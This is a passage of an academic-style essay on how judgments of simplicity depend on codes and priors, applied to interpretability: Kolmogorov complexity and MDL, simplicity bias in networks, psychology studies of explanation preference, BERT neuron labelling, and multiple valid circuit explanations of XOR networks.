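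Choosing a code is formally equivalent to choosing a prior, but a researcher may choose a code for convenience without holding the matching belief. Their conclusions will still be the same as those of someone who holds it, and will need the same defence. Gauderis and colleagues began with probabilities and derived code lengths from them. A researcher who begins with the lengths makes the same choice less openly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that calling something simple is relative to a code in exactly the way that calling it probable is relative to a distribution. This applies to every count in bits, including those researchers use to compare dictionaries of features.

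Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this dependence into their notation, writing an explanation's description length as $|E|_B$ and its prior as $P(E\mid B)$, both relative to a background theory *B*. They list the two as separate virtues. But if the code used to measure description length matches the probabilities, the two are the same quantity on different scales, so a researcher who credits an explanation for both counts one belief twice.

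Their definition of hard-to-vary explanations also depends on the code. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the value of

$$\log P(D\mid E)-k(E)$$

where *k* is a measure of complexity. If *k* is a code length and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. The language matters a second time here, because an edit consists of inserting, deleting or replacing symbols, and two explanations that are one edit apart in one language may be far apart in another.

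### Two analysts with different codes

Evidence can correct for a badly chosen code. Suppose analysts A and B compare explanations E1 and E2. In A's code, E1 takes 2 bits and E2 takes 6. In B's code, E1 takes 6 bits and E2 takes 2. In both codes, every hundred observations take another 10 bits under E1 and 8 bits under E2. After 300 observations, E2 has the shorter total even in A's code, at 30 bits to E1's 32.

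| Observations | A's total for E1 | A's total for E2 | B's total for E1 | B's total for E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 100 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| 200 | 22 | 22 | 26 | 18 |
| 300 | 32 | 30 | 36 | 26 |

After a hundred observations, A prefers E1, at 12 bits to E2's 14, and B prefers E2, at 10 bits to E1's 16. A has a tie at two hundred observations and agrees with B after that. In terms of probability, A initially considered E1 16 times as probable as E2. Each hundred observations are four times as probable under E2 as under E1, so two hundred exactly cancel A's initial preference.

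The number of observations A needs is the initial gap in length divided by the bits E2 saves per observation, which here is 4 divided by 0.02, or 200. If E2 saved a hundredth as much per observation, A would need 20,000.

If E2 saved no bits on the data, A would never come to prefer it. Suppose both explanations need 10 bits to encode every hundred observations. After a million observations, A's totals are 100,002 bits for E1 and 100,006 for E2, and B's are the reverse. The four-bit difference is tiny compared with the totals, but A still favors E1 by odds of 16 to 1, and B favors E2 by the same odds.

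Ruth and Paul are in this position, so more of the same data won't help them.

### Changing the computer

Kolmogorov complexity might seem to avoid the problem, because a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given a suitable translator. Let *K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x* on a universal computer U, and let V be another universal computer. Someone can write a translator that lets V run U's programs. Putting this translator in front of U's shortest program for *x* gives a program that produces *x* on V, so *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*) is at most *K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) plus the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction. There is therefore a constant *c*, which depends on the two computers but not on *x*, such that

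$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\qquad\text{for every }x$$

This is the invariance theorem, which Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. If the translators are 10,000 bits long, the choice of computer hardly matters for a file of a billion bits. But Ruth's tables contain only 64 bits. Grünwald warns in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the theorem is of little use for small samples, where the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a programming language's syntax.

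Sterkenburg's objection concerns whether people choose the computers or the object first. If they fix two computers and then study longer and longer sequences, the two complexities per symbol converge. But if they fix one object and then choose the computers, the difference between the two complexities "can be literally anything".

Someone who prefers Ruth's explanation can modify an ordinary universal computer so that the one-bit program 0 prints it, and every other program must be preceded by a 1 and 999 zeros. The modified computer is still universal, because it can run everything the original could. But Ruth's explanation now has a complexity of one bit, and Paul's is a thousand bits more complex than before. Someone who prefers Paul's could build the opposite machine, and could make the difference larger by requiring a million zeros.

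### Natural machines and worst-case codes

A defender of Kolmogorov complexity can exclude the worst cases by allowing only natural machines, which have no particular explanation built in. It is harder to say what makes a machine natural. Preferring machines with short descriptions requires choosing a language to describe them in, and preferring familiar machines is an appeal to entrenchment. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a most natural machine, but he suspects they would amount to arguments for particular assumptions about the data. Even two natural description languages, one with built-in lookup tables and one in which loops can be written very briefly, could easily disagree about whether Ruth's or Paul's explanation is simpler, because the two are nearly tied.

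Another safeguard is to fix the code in advance. Grünwald points out that anyone who has seen the data can design a code that reduces them to a single bit, but doing so before seeing them takes luck. A code chosen beforehand has less than one chance in a million of shortening the results of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits. If Ruth and Paul agreed on a code before examining the network, they could not tailor it to their results, but they could still choose one that suits their expectations.

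The most developed reply comes from the minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. People using its early form choose the hypothesis with the smallest total *L*(*E*) + *L*(*D* | *E*), as the two analysts did. Grünwald accepts that this can depend on an arbitrary choice of code. In the refined form, statisticians work with a family of hypotheses, such as coins with every possible bias, rather than encoding them individually. They then find the minimax code for the data, which is the code with the smallest worst-case regret. The regret is the number of extra bits the code needs compared with the family member that fits the data best.

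For the coin, the minimax code gives each sequence *x* the probability

$$P(x)=\frac{\max_p P_p(x)}{\sum_y \max_p P_p(y)}$$

where the sum covers all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses. The sum is about 4.66, and its logarithm, 2.22 bits, measures how flexible the family is. The best-fitting bias for seven heads is 0.7, which encodes the sequence in 8.81 bits. Adding the charge for flexibility gives 11.03 bits. A family that contains only the fair coin has no flexibility to pay for, so its total is 10 bits, and the fair coin wins by about 2 to 1. Its lead was 1.29 to 1 with a uniform prior and 1.79 to 1 with Jeffreys's.

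This result requires no prior over the bias and does not depend on how the parameter is expressed. The minimax charge also captures differences that a parameter count misses. Grünwald describes two models of how brightness depends on light intensity, Stevens's and Fechner's, each with two free parameters. When researchers fitted both models to many small samples generated from Fechner's model, Stevens's fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials. Stevens's model is more flexible, so its minimax charge is larger.

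This is a strong answer to the complaint that description length is arbitrary, but it has limits. For nearly every family whose observations have no upper or lower bound, including the normal curve with an unknown mean, the sum in the formula is infinite. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) address this by weighting the members of the family with a "luckiness function". Someone has to choose this function, and it works much like a prior, though it need not be a probability distribution. A prior can reappear even where no weighting is necessary. Grünwald and Roos note that for coin tosses, the minimax code becomes practically indistinguishable from Jeffreys's prior as the number of tosses grows.

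The method also compares families of explanations, and Ruth and Paul have only two finished explanations. A family with one member has a charge of zero, so Ruth's completed tables and Paul's counting rule would tie. Ruth's tables would have a large charge if they counted as one member of the family of all possible tables, but somebody has to choose the family before the minimax calculation can begin.

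Grünwald regards the preference for simple models as a strategy for predicting well from small samples, and a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He doesn't claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Like Sober's point about noisy data, his view gives Ruth and Paul no reason to prefer either account.

### Networks that favour simple functions

Perhaps researchers should base their choice of code on the network itself. If training tends to produce simple functions, then the right prior is a matter of fact that they can measure.

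In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023, published in Nature Communications in 2025), Mingard and colleagues measured how often networks with random parameters compute each function. Some of their networks had seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, which gives 128 input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They set the parameters of ten-layer networks at random a hundred million times and recorded which function each network computed. Some functions appeared far more often than others, and the frequent ones were simple. If all functions were equally probable, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. They measured a function's simplicity by how well a version of the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm could compress its list of outputs. The probability of a function roughly halved with every extra bit of complexity.

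The strength of this bias depends on the set-up. When Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters from a much wider range, they still found a bias, but it was weaker. Most of these networks computed complex functions, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones.

Random sampling involves no training, so the argument also requires that training picks among the functions that fit the data in roughly the same proportions as random sampling does. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied networks trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour and a small watermark also gave clues. Colour was the simplest clue, and the watermarks were the hardest to learn because the networks had to memorise many patterns.

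Marty and colleagues' theory uses the same arithmetic as the two analysts' table, with a fixed description length for each model and a description length for the data that grows with the number of examples. It predicts that networks will rely on simple clues when data are scarce and move to more complex, more accurate ones as data accumulate. They report that the networks followed the predicted sequence. They also note that a learning algorithm can have prior knowledge built into its basic operations, which changes what counts as a short description for it.

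These experiments are better evidence than anything Ruth or Paul could get by reflecting on simplicity. They support the kind of justification Sober asks for, namely a fact about the subject. Someone might then argue that simple explanations of networks deserve trust because networks favour simple functions. In 2026, philosophers criticised the appeal to simplicity in this research on two grounds.

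Sterkenburg questions whether Mingard and colleagues' finding is connected to a universal standard of simplicity. They treat Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and see a similarity between their networks and Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives more weight to data with shorter programs. Sterkenburg replies that any prediction method a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's if one picks a suitable universal machine. He accepts that the finding is interesting. But it identifies a bias towards functions that one type of algorithm compresses well, and researchers still have to find out for which data that bias is appropriate.

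Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to using the simplicity bias to explain why networks predict new data well. Large networks can fit even randomly labelled images almost perfectly, so the classical theory, which guarantees good predictions for simple families of models, does not apply to them. Researchers have therefore proposed that training selects a simple model from a very flexible family. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of the family, and they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model. A family and its members can differ in simplicity. The family of curves sin(*ax*) has only one adjustable number but is so flexible that the classical guarantee fails, while a small family made up entirely of complicated models can still have the guarantee.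 The closest results they found for individual models depend on a prior, and are useful only if the models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under that prior.

They object that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an established principle, though they don't deny that networks have the bias. The objection matters less to Ruth and Paul, who don't need to explain why their network predicts well. But it does mean that they can't treat the success of neural networks as proof that simplicity in general is a sign of truth.

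### Simple functions with complicated mechanisms

A more direct problem with the argument from networks to explanations is that Mingard and colleagues measured the simplicity of functions, not of decompositions. Their measure would therefore give Ruth's and Paul's accounts the same score.

A simple mechanism does guarantee a simple function. Given a description of a mechanism *M*, a short program can run it on every input and print the outputs. The complexity of the function *f* is therefore at most that of the mechanism plus a constant for the program that runs it:

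$$K(f)\le K(M)+c$$

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose the bracket network also contains a large, irregular set of neurons and a second set that exactly cancels the first set's effect on the output. The function is just as simple, but a full description of the mechanism now has to include both sets. Training that rewards only correct outputs would not remove them, though a penalty on large weights might.

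Simple functions are probable in the random sampling because many parameter settings compute them. Some settings that compute the same function differ only trivially, for instance because two neurons are swapped, but others may compute it by quite different mechanisms. A count of functions groups all these settings together.

The shortest program for a function may be one that the network can't run. Paul's rule is short because it repeats one step eight times, but a three-layer network can't perform eight steps in a row. It could compute all eight counts in parallel and then check them, but that mechanism differs from Paul's running count and needs more parts. Ruth's mechanism, which does two lookups at once and then a comparison, might suit such a network better, even though it has a longer description.

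## How people judge simplicity in explanations and neuron labels

If Ruth and Paul ask their colleagues which account seems simpler, how useful the answers are depends on how well people's sense of simplicity matches the probabilities. Psychologists have measured this, mostly with invented diseases, for which they can calculate the right answer.

### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms. Two other diseases always cause one symptom each, so the alien might have both of those instead. The first experiment had 48 participants. Of those who weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. When asked why, 39 per cent of those who chose it said it was more likely,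 and 17 per cent mentioned simplicity.

Those who said the single disease was more likely may have been right, because if all three diseases are equally rare, having one is more probable than having two. In the second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens. The figures for the other two ranged from 50 each to 610 and 620. With the highest figures, about 504 aliens would have both diseases, ten times as many as have the single disease. Each student saw only one of eight sets of figures. In a third experiment, 108 students saw no figures and instead watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative.

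| Odds, one disease against two | Probability of one disease, if it must be one or the other | Chose one disease, from figures | Chose one disease, from slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% | not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The students took the figures into account, but as a group they chose as if the single disease had started out about four times as probable as the pair (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The pair therefore had to be about four times as probable before half the students chose it. With the slides, the factor was closer to two. These estimates assume that people choose an explanation about as often as it is true. Someone who always picked the more probable explanation would never have chosen the single disease in the last four rows.

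The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. At odds of 2 to 3, 61 per cent had chosen the single disease, but only 17 per cent did when she also told them how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Nobody has counted how many networks use tables and how many use running counts, so Ruth and Paul's colleagues would be judging without such figures, as the students were when simplicity influenced them most.

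### Where the preference enters Bayes' rule

In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) examined which part of the reasoning simplicity affects. They gave 233 American adults similar scenarios without base rates. Participants rated each explanation from 0 to 100, either for its probability given the symptoms or for how satisfying it was, and then estimated its prior probability and its likelihood.

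On average, participants gave the single disease a higher prior than the pair (33 per cent to 23) and a higher likelihood (81 per cent to 66). An earlier paper by Johnson, Valenti and Keil, *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, found that people gave the pair the higher likelihood. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording that changed how likely it seemed that two symptoms would occur together.

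Participants' priors and likelihoods accounted for only part of the preference. They rated the single disease 35 points more probable than the pair, and adjusting for their own priors and likelihoods reduced the gap only to 28 points. In a second study, another 233 adults were given the priors and likelihoods as facts, using numbers from participants in the first study. The adjusted gap in probability fell to 13 points, while the gap in satisfaction barely changed, from 28 points to 24. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people use simplicity as a shortcut when a posterior probability is hard to work out, and that they also find simple explanations satisfying for reasons unrelated to probability.

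The remaining 13 points look like the bonus that van Fraassen's preacher persuaded Peter to add, since these participants were given the inputs to Bayes' rule and still favoured the simpler explanation. Some of the gap may come from the statistical analysis, which adds the effects of priors and likelihoods, while Bayes' rule multiplies them. However, the overall effect of simplicity hardly changed when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo let priors and likelihoods interact in the analysis.

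### Causes that people leave out

A later paper by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, *Inside Ockham's Razor*, proposes a mechanism for the preference for simpler explanations. Suppose a museum clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would cause one and a winding malfunction the other. Someone who blames the spring-plugs might mean that the gears and winding are fine, or might have no view about them. The paper uses Sober's terms for these two readings, calling the first atheist and the second agnostic. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that people tend to treat explanations as agnostic even when the wording plainly rules out the other causes.

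The difference matters when causes are common. If each fault occurs independently in 20 per cent of clocks, the probability of misplaced spring-plugs alone is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.128. The probability of the other two faults without misplaced spring-plugs is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.032, so the single cause is four times as probable. If each fault occurs in 80 per cent of clocks, the two-fault explanation is four times as probable. But someone who ignores the absent causes compares 0.8 with 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and still prefers the single cause.

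In the first of three studies, 291 adults compared explanations that explicitly ruled out the other causes, on a scale from −5 (favouring the pair of causes) to 5 (favouring the single cause). Those who rated how probable the explanations were given the effects averaged 1.8 when the causes were rare and 1.1 when they were common, so they still leaned towards the single cause when the pair was four times as probable. Among the participants who saw both conditions, 43 per cent always preferred the single cause, and only 14 per cent correctly switched from the single cause when causes were rare to the pair when they were common.

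If people ignore absent causes, making the absences more noticeable should weaken the preference. The second study, with 389 adults, used factory machines that needed oil. When refilling an extra machine would have changed the observation to be explained, 34 per cent of participants switched correctly, compared with 16 per cent when it would have made no difference. In the third study, 302 adults read about machines that were either on or off, or in high-power or low-power mode. With on and off, the average rating fell from 2.5 when running machines were rare to −0.9 when they were common. With the two power modes, it fell from 2.2 to −1.9, close to a full reversal.

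This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it may not rule out others. In the power-mode version, both explanations mention three active machines, so any other kind of preference for fewer causes would have disappeared too. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that people may also like simple explanations because they are easier to process.

The same distinction makes a large difference to Lombrozo's earlier results. Her odds of 1 to 10 are calculated with agnostic diagnoses, which leave open whether the patient has any of the other diseases. If a student instead took each diagnosis to rule out the remaining diseases, the pair was about 290 times as probable as the single disease. Even so, 39 per cent of students chose the single disease.

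People may make the same mistake when they judge circuits. The claim that five components carry out a behaviour usually implies that the thousands of others contribute little. Someone who finds the circuit simple because it has only five components may overlook how much the claim implies about the rest.

### Beliefs that change what seems simple

In these experiments, simplicity changes how probable people think an explanation is. Whether people judge simplicity independently of their prior beliefs depends on the reverse effect, in which beliefs change how simple an explanation seems. The disease and clock experiments could not detect that effect, because the psychologists defined simplicity in advance as the number of causes and never asked participants which explanation seemed simpler. Lombrozo also gave each alien a made-up symptom, such as sore minttels, to limit how much students could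 rely on prior beliefs.

Whether people seem to prefer simple explanations depends partly on how simplicity is defined. According to Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, so a cause doesn't count against an explanation if something else in the explanation accounts for it. They also mention three papers in which people rated simplicity or complexity for themselves, and these most often found a preference for complex explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults with three arrangements of causes and effects, and found a strong preference for simplicity in one, a modest preference in another and a preference for complexity in the third.

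Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about a subject affect how much weight they give to simplicity. Johnson and colleagues found stronger preferences for simple explanations of physical events than of social ones, which fits Salmon's remark that anthropologists distrust very simple hypotheses. But this evidence concerns how much people trust simplicity, whereas Ruth and Paul disagree about which explanation is simpler. In the clock study, participants' own beliefs about how common the causes were had no detectable effect on their answers, but they had just read the frequencies they were supposed to use.

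There is less evidence on expertise. In a 1994 experiment by David Lagnado, which Lombrozo describes, 20 computer science graduate students made a similar diagnosis, and none preferred the single-disease explanation when it was less probable. This may have little to do with their training, because Lagnado also told them the probability of having both diseases, and Lombrozo's own students mostly dropped the preference when given similar information. Each of Lagnado's students also saw several versions of the problem with different probabilities, which made the purpose of the experiment easy to guess.

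There is better evidence that committing to an explanation can change what people believe about the data. In the slide experiment, about 7 per cent of aliens had the single disease. When the pair was twice as probable, students who chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, against 8 per cent for those who chose the pair. Lombrozo thinks the choice caused the overestimate, because the two groups gave similar estimates when the single disease was less improbable. That seems plausible, but she didn't randomly assign students to explanations.

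To test directly whether training affects people's judgments of simplicity, psychologists could teach some programmers to solve problems with lookup tables and others with counters, then ask both groups whether Ruth's or Paul's explanation is simpler. If the groups gave different answers, the difference would have to come from their training.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Researchers who label neurons have to come up with explanations as well as judge them. They often collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for something they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this method can fail in BERT, an early language model.

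Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in 1940. The sentences from novels that did so showed characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have had good reason to label it a song-title neuron.

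Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the sentences furthest along a random direction in BERT's activations, and others contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether the sentences were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons and 82 per cent of the random directions, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. Across the four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

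The patterns in the top sentences were real, since the annotators found far fewer in random sets. But they would have been wrong to assume that the same pattern held everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and that sentences with similar activations tend to resemble each other. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore probably have something in common, even if the direction has no single meaning. Some directions did have a stable connection to words: for 1.9 per cent of the word and neuron pairs they tested, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce.

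A label such as "song titles on Quora, dated events on Wikipedia" sounds artificial in the way "grue" does, because what it picks out depends on the dataset. It would still have predicted neuron 221's top-activating sentences better than "song titles". A labeller who rejected it as artificial would have been relying on a belief that a neuron's meaning stays the same across datasets.

The annotators also differed in how many patterns they found. One averaged 0.56 per direction and another averaged 1.6, though they didn't all annotate the same sets. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern. Some people apparently need much less evidence than others to accept a single concept, and an independent standard would have to remove that kind of difference.

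### Labels written by language models

Language models now do most of this labelling because there are too many features for people to inspect. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. It routinely yields between 100,000 and 10 million features per model, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces most current methods to 2023 work in which GPT-4 described neurons in the smaller model GPT-2. GPT-4 read the text that activated a neuron most strongly, wrote a description, and then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026).

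This score measures accuracy, and a simple label can be inaccurate because it is too narrow or too broad. Suppose a feature is active on 2,000 of 100,000 sentences, half of them about songs and half about dates. The label "songs" correctly predicts 1,000 of these with no false positives, for a correlation of 0.70. A vaguer label that covers all 2,000 sentences plus 2,000 irrelevant ones also scores 0.70, so you can't tell from the score alone which kind of error a label makes. If the test sentences came from a dataset with no dates in it, "songs" would score 1.

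*Descriptive Collision* reports two criticisms of the scores that resemble the findings about BERT. One is that methods which give each feature a single explanation miss features with several meanings. The other is that random baselines can score as well as trained autoencoders, much as random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons. The paper adds that even an accurate description may fit many features, so a label like "songs" could be right about each of fifty features and still not distinguish them.

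The criticism that labels miss some of a neuron's meanings suggests that automated labels are often too simple. It doesn't show that language models are biased toward simple explanations, because researchers ask them for short descriptions. To separate any such bias from the effect of the instruction, researchers could let the model write at any length and check whether it still left out some of the meanings. They could also show the model weaker examples as well as the strongest ones. *Circuit Insights* cites work in which descriptions improved when the labeller also considered which outputs a feature promotes.

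Another approach is to restrict the language of the labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language, built from basic patterns and rules for combining them. The resulting labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people understand what features respond to. The structure also let the researchers measure how complex features are in different layers. Restricting the language makes labels depend less on who or what writes them, but the measured complexity then depends on which patterns the researchers chose as basic, as any description length depends on its code. A feature that matches one basic pattern will count as simpler than one that needs a combination of five.

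### From students to researchers

It is unclear how far the disease experiments apply to interpretability researchers. Most participants were students or online volunteers who spent a few minutes choosing between prewritten explanations. Researchers have to generate their own, and Lombrozo suspects that simplicity has a stronger influence when people do this, because they may never think of the complex alternatives. Researchers can also run another experiment before deciding.

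The kind of explanation differs too. The students knew which diseases existed and had to decide which ones this alien had. Lombrozo points out that scientists more often use simplicity to decide what kinds of things exist, and that people may reason differently about the two questions. Ruth and Paul's dispute involves both, since lookup tables and counters are familiar, but it is still unsettled which internal parts should count as one table or one counter.

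Mathematical training may protect researchers less than they expect. In Lombrozo's second experiment, 69 per cent of the students correctly solved a problem that required the same multiplication as the diagnosis, but they were hardly less likely than the others to choose the single disease. In a later experiment, she asked 24 students for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one. This time, the students who could do the calculation chose the single disease less often. Ruth and Paul should probably ask their colleagues which explanation is more likely and, separately, which seems simpler.

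The BERT annotations are closer to interpretability work because Bolukbasi and colleagues did the annotating themselves. They found patterns in random sentences and disagreed about them, even though they knew some of the sets were random.

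## An XOR network whose candidate explanations can be enumerated

The annotators who labelled BERT's neurons could consider only the patterns they happened to notice. Researchers who explain circuits have the same limitation, so the best explanation they find may be, in van Fraassen's phrase, the best of a bad lot. In a small enough network, however, a computer can generate and test every candidate explanation of a given kind.

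Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense, given the criteria researchers normally use. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that has learned XOR, or "exclusive or". XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

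### Two algorithms for XOR

Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler logic gates. An exclusion algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 (A OR B) and that the inputs are not both 1 (A NAND B), and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. A cases algorithm checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

| A, B | A OR B | A NAND B | A alone | B alone | Output of both algorithms |
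|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same output but reach it by different steps. For example, the exclusion algorithm has the same intermediate values for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the cases algorithm has different values for the two.

A researcher can test either algorithm by patching, which in this use is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the network is processing 0, 0, and the researcher replaces the activation of the supposed OR neuron with its activation from a run on 1, 1. The exclusion algorithm predicts that the output will change to 1, because both checks now succeed. If that neuron carried "A alone", the output would stay at 0, because A alone is 0 for both inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of such swaps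 in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Both algorithms can score 100 per cent on the same network. For example, the first hidden layer could have one neuron that computes A OR B, one that computes A NAND B and one that copies A. In the second hidden layer, one neuron is active when all three of these are 1, which normally happens only when A alone is 1. Another is active when the OR and NAND neurons are 1 and the copy of A is 0, which normally happens only when B alone is 1. The third does nothing, and the network outputs 1 if either of the other two is active.

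If a researcher swaps the OR and NAND neurons in the first layer, the results always fit the exclusion algorithm, because the output is 1 exactly when both neurons are 1, whatever the value of the copy of A. Swaps in the second layer always fit the cases algorithm. One could say that this network runs both algorithms, one after the other, in which case neither is a complete explanation and the complete one is longer than either. A researcher who tested only one of them would get a perfect score and no sign that the explanation was incomplete.

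### What the enumeration found

Méloux and colleagues divide interpretability methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what algorithm it runs. They check how closely the circuit's outputs match the network's and whether the proposed logic gates consistently match the activations. In "what-then-where", researchers propose an algorithm, look for the neurons that carry out its steps, and test the result by interchange-intervention accuracy.

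With the where-then-what strategy, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR with perfect accuracy. The circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each as logic gates, or about 45,543 in total. With the what-then-where strategy, they tested only two algorithms and still found 159 perfect, minimal alignment maps, which match an algorithm's steps to particular neurons with no superfluous neurons.

The total of 45,543 probably overstates how many mechanisms are in dispute, because some interpretations differ only in their labels. For another small network, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* lists two formulas that use the same neurons but differ in which activation level means 0 and which means 1. Swapping the labels of both intermediate neurons in the exclusion algorithm also changes the description without changing what the neurons do. OR becomes NOR and NAND becomes AND, so the algorithm now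 checks whether the inputs are both 0 and whether they are both 1, and gives 1 if neither is true.

Researchers could try to count equivalent explanations as one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It tests this definition on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting ones. However, the definition works only relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so the number of rival explanations also depends on that choice.

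The enumeration has other limits. Méloux and colleagues considered only logic-gate interpretations, and in their larger searches they left out the densest circuits, those with a sparsity below 0.3. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has to get only four answers right.

### Larger networks and harder tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that one median count rose from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700. The counts fell when a network had to learn more tasks at once, up to four, probably because it had fewer spare units and each unit had to satisfy more requirements. But Méloux and colleagues report that the problem persisted in these networks, and also when they changed how long the networks trained or added noise. They also found 3,209 circuits in a network that classifies digits.

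*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study of small networks trained on Boolean tasks, also found that wider hidden layers produce many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, so they may not be a reliable way to get a network with a single explanation. On simpler tasks, the networks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, which shows that a network can have many circuits and still have a single underlying mechanism.

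### Choosing the simplest candidate

Méloux and colleagues say that neither simplicity, the obvious criterion, nor sparsity singled out one of the thousands of perfect explanations in their experiments. A further tie-breaker would have to specify what to count, and the two XOR algorithms show how much the choice of explanation depends on what is counted.

| Gates that count as one step | Steps in the exclusion algorithm | Steps in the cases algorithm |
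|---|---|---|
| Any two-input gate except XOR and its opposite | 3 | 3 |
| AND, OR and NOT | 4 | 5 |
| NAND only | 6 | 4 |

All three sets of gates are standard in logic and engineering. The exclusion and cases algorithms are equally simple under one set, exclusion is simpler under another, and cases is simpler under the third. In the NAND version of the cases algorithm, 0 means that a check succeeded, so that version also depends on how we label the activations. If XOR counted as a gate, one step would be enough, but the explanation wouldn't show how the network computes XOR.

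A researcher might choose the gates that a single neuron can compute. A neuron that activates when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold can compute any two-input gate except XOR and its opposite, XNOR. This is a better reason than convention because it depends on a fact about networks, but it leads to the tie in the top row.

Counting the components of a circuit involves similar choices. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal". Its example has six nodes, which compute B, A, A, A XOR B, A XOR B, and 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. The repeated nodes cancel, so the output always equals B.

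A circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it, as with the first five nodes together. It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, as with the nodes B, A and A, even though it is possible to remove two of these nodes together without breaking the circuit. It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it, as with the pair A and A XOR B. It is cardinally minimal if it has the fewest components possible, which here means the node B alone.

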